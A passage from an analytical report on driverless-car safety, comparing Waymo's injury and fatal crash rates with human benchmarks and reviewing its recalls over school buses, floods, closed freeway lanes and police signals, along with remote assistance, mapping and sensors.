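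The rest comes mostly from the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo's injury rates for human drivers fall to 1.33 in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, almost the same as the 1.33 and 1.73 in the IIHS study. In San Francisco, the rate falls only to 4.56, 3.6 times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The large disagreement is therefore in the city where Waymo's area differed most from its surroundings.

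Waymo's benchmark is the more appropriate one for a fleet that works in dense city streets. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is real, but its exact size is uncertain because the benchmark depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street. If that model made the city's human rate twice as high as it should be, Waymo's reduction there would be 80 percent instead of 90. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47 percent lower than the IIHS rate of 1.27, though that comparison mixes two definitions of an injury crash and ignores both adjustments.

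The table also shows that Waymo's percentage reductions depend more on the human injury rate in each city than on Waymo's. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across these cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The larger reduction in San Francisco than in Los Angeles therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars drive better in San Francisco.

### What kinds of crashes driverless cars have

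*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. But this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet that halved its crashes of every type would still have the same mix.

Jang compared crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes of human drivers, using several definitions of a reportable crash. Under every definition, two types of crash made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes than of the human ones. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times.

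In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was rarely the one that ran into the vehicle ahead. There was about one striking driverless car for every eight struck, a ratio of 0.12, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. When Jang excluded Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but so few crashes remained that the interval runs from zero to 0.45.

A language model classified the crashes by type from their descriptions, and it was right only 74 percent of the time where Jang could check it against coded data. These errors don't weaken the result for single-vehicle crashes, because the model found every such crash in the check but also mislabeled some others as single-vehicle. Correcting for its errors therefore makes the driverless share even smaller.

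The result for turns is less certain because the coded data don't identify this type of crash. The model would have to have missed more than half of all such crashes to explain the whole difference. As another check, Jang counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. With this broader count, the driverless share was still 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but it rose above the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate. The data also don't show how many left turns each group made, so driverless cars may make fewer of the difficult ones.

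Jang didn't rely on the language model to determine which vehicle struck the other. The location of the damage showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Operators write the crash descriptions, and the model's output tended to follow their framing.

The same concern applies to people who read those descriptions. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving driverless Waymos in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 someone ran into it from a different direction. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and could plausibly have been at fault. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the reviewers questioned whether it should have been going more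 slowly before it braked.

Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, for example, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot while braking and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than cars driven by humans, even though such cautious cars might be expected to be hit from behind more often. With 13 crashes, the difference could be due to chance.

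Driverless cars have few single-vehicle crashes, which fits what we know about human drivers, who fall asleep, drive drunk and take bends too fast. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do. A driverless car avoids such crashes by monitoring the road continuously and obeying the speed limit, neither of which requires much flexibility.

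Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because no one is inside to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's crashes, 31 had no one aboard. Jang found that injuries occurred in 14 percent of the more severe driverless crashes when the car was empty and 44 percent when it had passengers, compared with 66 percent of crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. They can't explain most of Waymo's lower injury rate, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of airbag crashes was lower by the same 82 percent.

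### What the mileage can show about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and have only a few. If a fleet has had none in n miles, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n per mile. This is known as the "rule of three." If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of no fatal crash in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to about 5 percent when λn reaches 3.

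In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was lower than the American rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Measuring the fleet's rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the simple rule doesn't apply. RAND's human rate is also wrong for this comparison because it counts deaths on all roads, while a fleet's record counts the fatal crashes its cars were in, so far mostly on city streets. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the four urban areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about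 six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Understanding AI describes another fatal crash that September, in which a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was entering a parking lot, throwing the rider in front of another vehicle. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, so there may have been more.

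If there were exactly two fatal crashes by June 2026, the result is suggestive but not quite conclusive, because a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer in that distance about 6 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent confidence with two, Waymo would need a total of about 286 million miles, which it would reach in less than another month at its recent pace. A third fatal crash would raise that to about 350 million. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, and that one person went to the hospital with life-threatening injuries. A single crash like that can change the result if someone dies. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths.

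The much larger gap in serious injuries, about three crashes against 58, makes a lower death rate likely, since many of those crashes could have killed someone. But all of these calculations assume that crashes happen independently. This is reasonable for human drivers and for cars that other people run into, but less so for a fleet whose cars share software. A single fault like system B's could cause many crashes in a short time after years of good results, and confidence intervals based on past mileage don't allow for this.

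### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for the other companies.

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. By the rule of three, a fleet in Austin would have to drive about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its injury crash rate was lower than Waymo's human benchmark for that city. Without Tesla's mileage, readers can't tell whether its fleet drove that far without one. Tesla also redacts the descriptions of its crashes, so readers can't judge who caused them.

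Zoox, which Amazon owns, had five injury crashes in the same period, and the shuttle company May Mobility had two. These counts include crashes of cars with a safety driver aboard, which makes them even harder to interpret. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. This kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, shows why Waymo's results don't automatically apply to other companies. It had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, 38 of them in 2023. That October, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but this car should have stayed where it was.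 The Scottsdale car made the opposite mistake when it stayed on the teenager's foot.

China has driverless fleets similar in size to Waymo's but no public crash data. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. Steven Shladover, a professor at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that government censors remove posts from the public about automated cars crashing or having problems. One large failure still became public in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have resulted. Calculations that assume crashes are independent are unreliable because many cars can fail at once, as they did in Wuhan.

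### What a low average does and doesn't cover

Waymo's record shows that a data-driven system can match human drivers on average, at least on the mapped streets of these five cities. Two research teams reached this conclusion using different methods, and insurance claims data support it. Jang warns in a pricing paper that each software release changes the risk, so data from older miles may not reflect the current system. But more than a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026, and the overall reduction in crashes held steady as those miles were added.

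The result also doesn't seem to depend on comparing Waymo with drunk or distracted people, although no one has measured a crash rate for attentive drivers in these cities. As a rough estimate, if leaving out drunk drivers lowered the human injury crash rate by 30 percent, the share of deaths linked to alcohol, the rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles. Dingus found that people are distracted half the time, at double the risk, so leaving out distraction would lower the rate by about another third, to about 1.8. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 60 percent lower.

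The claim about averages doesn't extend to snow, which these cities rarely get, or to freeways, which the benchmark excludes. Analysts have also pointed to Waymo's reliance on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). There is some evidence that good average performance carries over to a new city. In Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to its published comparison in June, the cars' injury crash rate is 87 percent lower than the human rate, although Waymo had prepared for the city before opening the service there.

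Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in many of the challenging situations people face. It says that its fleet regularly meets such situations, as when a pedestrian suddenly appears from behind a parked car or a driver runs a red light. The argument works for those cases, but situations that a fleet meets regularly are well represented in its training data. The skeptics' claim is about situations that are poorly represented in that data.

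As with human drivers, the low average crash rate does limit the total harm from rare situations. In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of odd scene, where a car meets one such scene every thousand miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 271,000 of them by June 2026. Even if all 183 injury crashes had happened in these scenes, that would be one crash for every 1,480 scenes. So if real roads resemble the example, these cars don't often hurt people when something odd happens, whether because they handle it well, stop in time or get help from remote staff.

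The crash rate is much weaker evidence of how the cars handle any one kind of scene. Over the same distance, the fleet would have met each kind only about 27 times. If its cars did the wrong thing every time, and one such mistake in a hundred injured somebody, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 0.3. The cars could therefore have failed all 27 times without adding an injury crash to Waymo's total.

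## Repeated failures of driverless cars in unusual situations

Waymo's cars have failed repeatedly in a few kinds of unusual situation. Almost none of these failures hurt anyone, so they barely affect the company's crash rates. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from recall reports, which give dates, causes and repairs. A company that finds a safety defect has to file one with NHTSA, even if the repair is only a software update. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls, over stopped school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes (twice) and police directing traffic by hand.

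### Stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta passed such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed footage from its own buses. None of its bus drivers had mentioned a problem, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a letter to Waymo that November, the district listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

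Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars slowed or stopped for school buses but drove on too early. A feature keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. The district's count began in August, before most of the fleet had the new release, so this defect may not explain all 19 violations.

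The first case Waymo knows of happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent a repair to all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. It linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the defect. NHTSA's defects office asked in a November 24 email whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on December 10 for 3,067 cars. It refused the district's request to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its repaired software now did better than human drivers in these situations.

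The violations continued after the repair. Five of the 19 came after Waymo's November 5 letter assuring the district that the updates were in place, though some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. A delayed update can't explain a December 1 video, described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*, of a Waymo passing a bus that had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

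NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished the repair, though the total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may have worked, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and schools were closed for part of that time.

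The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, described one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was traveling east on an undivided street in Austin when a westbound bus stopped to pick up students. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, a remote worker in Michigan answered "No." The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

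The software had done better than the drivers around it until it received the wrong answer. But it had needed help with something that a person looking at the bus could normally see at once, so the car's robustness in this case depended on the person who answered.

In 2024, the national association of state school-transportation directors estimated that American drivers illegally pass school buses about 45 million times in a school year. Austin had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before the district began ticketing drivers caught on bus cameras, and now has a little over 7,000, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

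Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that Waymo cars committed 24 of more than 7,000 such violations. If the two counts cover the same months, Waymo's violation rate would equal that of other vehicles if Waymos made up about one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which would be right if Waymo's share of those vehicles was about one in 2,900. Without knowing the share, one can't confirm either Koopman's estimate or Waymo's claim to be better than people.

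Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, thought repeat offenses mattered more. About 98 percent of the people who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second one, while Waymo got 24. This is limited evidence that people learn better from tickets, because Austin has nearly a million residents and most drivers would go a semester without a ticket whether or not they had learned anything. Waymo's cars there also drove about 20.5 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026, as much as about 1,300 average drivers. The fall of at least 30 percent in total violations is better evidence that tickets change people's behavior. Waymo should have an advantage, since one repair can correct every car, but its first repair wasn't good enough.

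### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), and nobody was hurt. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

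Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes limits on where and when the cars may drive, which Waymo applied through weather-related controls and map changes. In the formula for the average failure rate, these limits lower p, how often a car meets a flooded road, but don't change f, the chance that it then fails. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) described the final remedy as still under development. Even if no Waymo has entered a flood since, the limits may simply have kept the cars away from deep water, and the software may still be unable to stop for it.

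Human drivers often drive into floodwater too. In 2008, Sharon Ashley and Walker Ashley counted 4,586 flood deaths in the United States from 1959 to 2005 and linked around 63 percent of them, or about 60 a year, to vehicles. The National Weather Service warns that a foot of rushing water can carry away most cars, and it has campaigned for years to persuade drivers to turn around.

These deaths can't be compared directly with one lost Waymo, because the Waymo was empty, and many people drive into floodwater and survive without being counted. But people don't cope reliably with floods. Like the Waymo, many of these drivers presumably saw the water and misjudged it. Floods are therefore a poor example for the skeptics' premise 3.

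### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have entered closed freeway lanes or ramps at least 24 times in 2026:

| Date | Entries | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, filed a recall and updated the software in June |
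| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Sent out an update on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | Entered lanes marked as closed with cones | Paused freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the failures happened because the software didn't always recognize construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars said it "started freaking out" near a merge (Washington Times, 2026). Waymo's update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, correct the priorities and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

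By October, the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall report, which describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The update of November 6 didn't prevent the three entries on November 9. The dates of some incidents are uncertain. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) says three cars entered the closure on US 101 on November 5. These may be the November 9 entries with a different date, or a separate incident already included in the eight.

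California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving took effect on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. The second recall covers 4,488 cars. At the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

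The 11 autumn entries took place over 40 days. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week. The fleet has grown since, so it probably drove more than four million miles a week in the autumn, or about 23 million miles over the 40 days. That is about one entry for every two million miles, which would take an average American driver about 190 years to drive.

However, that mileage includes city streets, where a car can't come to a closed freeway lane. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, the fleet entered a closed lane once every 200,000 freeway miles. That rate is still an average over all freeway driving, while robustness depends on how often a car enters a closed lane when it comes to one. The number of closed lanes the fleet came to over those 40 days isn't public. If it was 1,100, the cars failed at 1 percent of them, but if it was only 22, they failed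 at half.

Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. If the cars had made errors independently at the autumn's average rate, we would expect seven entries in one day about once in 50 million days. These failures are reproducible, like those of the hypothetical system B. A human driver who enters a work zone by mistake usually can't warn the next driver, but a fleet could in principle warn all its other cars. On those three days, any such warning came too late for several cars.

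Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the 13 spring entries caused no collisions or injuries, and Waymo reported none for the autumn. But 24 entries are too few to show that the danger is small. If 12 percent of such entries led to a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 24. That chance is higher if we account for entries on the same day at the same site, which aren't independent.

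Human drivers do much more harm in work zones than driverless cars do. According to federal figures, crashes there killed about 900 people a year in 2022 and 2023. In a 2024 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 64 percent of highway contractors said that at least one vehicle had crashed into their work zones in the past year. But many work-zone crashes are rear-end collisions in slow traffic and don't involve anyone driving into a closed lane. People also drive over 10,000 times as far as Waymo's cars do. No one knows how often people enter a closed lane without hitting anything, because this seldom leads to a report.

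### Police directing traffic

The other November recall also covers 4,488 cars. A Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the problem as failing to stay stopped when police signal. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, so it is too early to tell whether the update will keep the problem from recurring.

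Most drivers would keep waiting if a truck passed between them and the officer, because the officer hasn't withdrawn the instruction. This reasoning is close to the common sense Mitchell thought driving software lacked. But it isn't clear whether Waymo's system lost track of the officer, forgot the instruction or made some other mistake.

That month, another Waymo tried to pass a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave across all the lanes of a freeway to slow the vehicles behind them. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalled being confused by a traffic break for the first time after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway, because an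 officer swerving with the lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

This is a good example of premise 3, because a driver in a new situation worked out the right response from what they knew about police. It's only one person's account, and there is no national count of how often drivers ignore police signals. But staying behind a weaving police car takes so little driving skill that most people would probably do it the first time.

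### Missing understanding or ordinary defects

One explanation of these failures is that the software doesn't understand the situations it is in. In several cases, the cars detected what mattered but still did the wrong thing. Some stopped for school buses, then drove on to avoid holding up a priority vehicle. Someone who knows why traffic stops for a school bus would put the children's safety ahead of clearing the road. Another car detected deep water and slowed down, but still drove in. The research model TransFuser++ failed in a similar way at a blocked road in Fail2Drive.

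Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks school buses are the kind of problem that end-to-end learning would struggle with. They are fairly rare and have their own rules, and the stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. Austin's director of school transportation, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, though some didn't stop at all. A network that had confused the two kinds of sign would behave like this, but so would a car with the fault Waymo described, where it stops for the bus and then moves off to avoid blocking it. Video of the cars therefore can't show which explanation is right, and Koopman didn't claim to know the cause.

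The other explanation is that these are ordinary software defects. Waymo traced the school-bus problem to its August release, which upset the balance between two parts of the system. An update can cause this kind of problem even in software that uses no machine learning. Koopman shares Jang's concern that safe miles on older software may not predict how a new release behaves, and the many miles driven before the August release did not predict the school-bus problem.

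A good way to decide between the two explanations is to check whether fixing one failure prevents similar ones. If the cars understood what a closed road is, a fix for one kind of closure should help with others. The record on freeways is discouraging. Waymo took measures in April after its cars failed at ramp-closure signs, but a month later they drove between cones. In June, it updated the software to recognize construction zones better, yet cars entered closed lanes again in October. The June update also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. That might not help in a case like the one on Interstate 280, where police were slowing traffic on a freeway that was still open.

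Most drivers understand that a closure sign, a row of cones and a police car weaving across the lanes all mean the road ahead is temporarily closed. Waymo seems to have had to deal with each of them separately. This looks like Chollet's local generalization, and it is the best evidence here that the cars lack understanding. It isn't conclusive, because each fix may have greatly reduced the cars' failure rate at closures while the growing fleet encountered more closures.

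These situations are uncommon but not novel. A single driver may seldom encounter a flooded road or a traffic break, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week should encounter closed lanes and school buses regularly, and Waymo can simulate more of them. The failures are therefore little evidence of how the cars would handle a situation nobody had prepared them for. They are evidence against the hope that developers can fix rare problems soon after seeing them, although Waymo may have given these problems less attention because they caused so little harm.

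The human statistics are also a poor measure of how well people understand these situations, because many of the drivers who pass stopped school buses or drive into floods probably know they shouldn't.

A reader who replied to Koopman asked whether failures in rare situations are acceptable if driverless cars prevent many more deaths and injuries overall. Based on the crash figures so far, they may well be. That is a reason to allow the cars on the road, but it doesn't make them robust in the situations where they fail.

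The number of failures a defect causes also depends on the size of the fleet. It is roughly the number of times the fleet meets the situation each week, multiplied by the chance of failing each time and the number of weeks until a repair works. Austin had about 1.5 school-bus violations a week, and eight weeks passed between the first case Waymo knows of and the end of the update. That gives about 12 violations, which happens to be the number of citations Waymo linked to the defect.

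Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems "recall by recall." The company reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times as many as it recalled in November. If the larger fleet encountered stopped buses four and a half times as often, Waymo would have to find and fix the same defect in 12 days instead of eight weeks to keep violations at 12. Waymo would also notice a defect sooner with a larger fleet, but engineers would still need time to find the cause, write a fix and test it.

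## What remote staff, maps and operating limits contribute

While engineers look for such repairs, other parts of the service limit the harm. Remote staff respond to the cars' requests for help, detailed maps supply the road layout, automatic checks can reject a planned path, and Waymo doesn't run its cars on some roads or in some weather. The crash rate therefore depends on the whole service, not only on the learned models.

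In the formula for the average failure rate, operating limits lower p and the other safeguards lower f. We can split f into m, the chance that the learned models would get the situation wrong by themselves, and c, the chance that nothing else in the service catches the mistake:

F = p₁m₁c₁ + p₂m₂c₂ + p₃m₃c₃ + …

Suppose the models would mishandle one strange junction in ten, and the other safeguards catch 99 of every 100 such mistakes. The service then fails at one strange junction in a thousand. A service with no backup would fail just as often if its models mishandled one in a thousand, so crash records can't distinguish the two cases. Passengers care about the service's failure rate, F, but the skeptics' claim is mostly about the models' own failure rate, m.

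### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what usually happens when a car comes to a scene that its software finds ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of cones that might close a lane or only shift it. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, to a suitably trained remote agent. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

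The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for remote staff to answer a request. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that it sometimes asks for help when it could confidently proceed. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean.

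The software also steers and brakes throughout, and can reject a remote worker's suggestion. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the sensors can detect the danger, but it works less well when the worker's answer concerns the thing the software was unsure about, as when a worker gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites that case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

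Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a report with NHTSA that classifies a crash as a remote operator collision. According to Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, the Chinese operators Apollo Go and WeRide also use remote driving.

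If remote staff don't answer, the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe state by itself. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck would pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can find such a place without help. In 2023 Marcus described ten driverless cars that had lost contact with their control center and stalled in the middle of a busy street.

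Remote staff can't always free a stopped car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way.

### What the companies disclose

The letters, and later correspondence with Markey's office, give these details:

| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff move the car directly? |
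|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Only at 2 mph, to get a stopped car onto the shoulder |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centers | 333 at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the staff, 80 back | No |
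| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |

As of February 2026, Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training. A car at 30 mph travels about three meters during a 250-millisecond delay, which would matter a great deal if someone in Manila were steering it. The delay matters less when remote staff only give advice, because the exchange takes several seconds anyway and the car has to manage without help in the meantime.

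Markey's office also criticizes Waymo for using overseas staff without American driver's licenses, but the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their remote staff help. Waymo also declined to list crashes or near misses that remote help contributed to, and Motional says it has had none.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove over four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 for each agent. Nobody can drive 23 cars at once, so the agents can't be doing most of the driving.

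The number of requests is much harder to infer, because the staffing figures are compatible with very different rates. In November 2023, Cruise confirmed that its cars relied on remote assistance every four to five miles. If Waymo's cars sent a request every five miles, each agent would receive 68 an hour, or one every 53 seconds. That would be possible if the software resolved most of them before an agent answered. If agents instead spent only a tenth of their time on requests and needed 30 seconds for each, they would answer one for every 28 miles driven.

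### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

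A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 8,400 requests an hour. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 12,000 arrive in an hour. By the end of that hour, 3,600 are waiting, and a new request waits about 26 minutes.

San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, says that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that such a jam is hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately.

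Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure." The software had a procedure for dark signals, but the service depended on agents who could help one car but not hundreds at once. Human drivers also got stuck that evening, but not because they were waiting for remote confirmation that they could cross. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which would address this weakness.

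### Maps, sensors and checks

Before Waymo opens in a city, it maps the position of lanes, signals, crosswalks and signs. A car then compares what its sensors detect with the map to work out exactly where it is. If a truck hides a stop sign, the sign is still on the map. The car also has the layout of a confusing junction stored before its first trip there, while a visiting driver would be new to it. People get a similar benefit from driving a route they know, and many use navigation apps, but they can also manage a junction that nobody has described to them.

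A map doesn't help with cones that a road crew put out an hour ago, and it can mislead software that relies on it too much.

Lidar measures distance even in the dark, radar measures speed and works well in fog, and cameras capture signs and colors. If cameras missed one pedestrian in a thousand and lidar missed one in a thousand for unrelated reasons, they would both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Heavy snow can impair both at once, so the real gain is smaller. The learned model also has to use what the sensors detect. In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ drove into a wall that its lidar could detect.

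People have no equivalent of lidar, which lets a car brake for an object without recognizing it. This partly makes up for the car's weaker understanding, but lidar doesn't let the car interpret a police officer's gesture.

Waymo's validation layer has a similar limit. It can block a path that would hit something, but it may let through a path into a closed lane if the software hasn't recognized that the lane is closed.

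### Staying off the road

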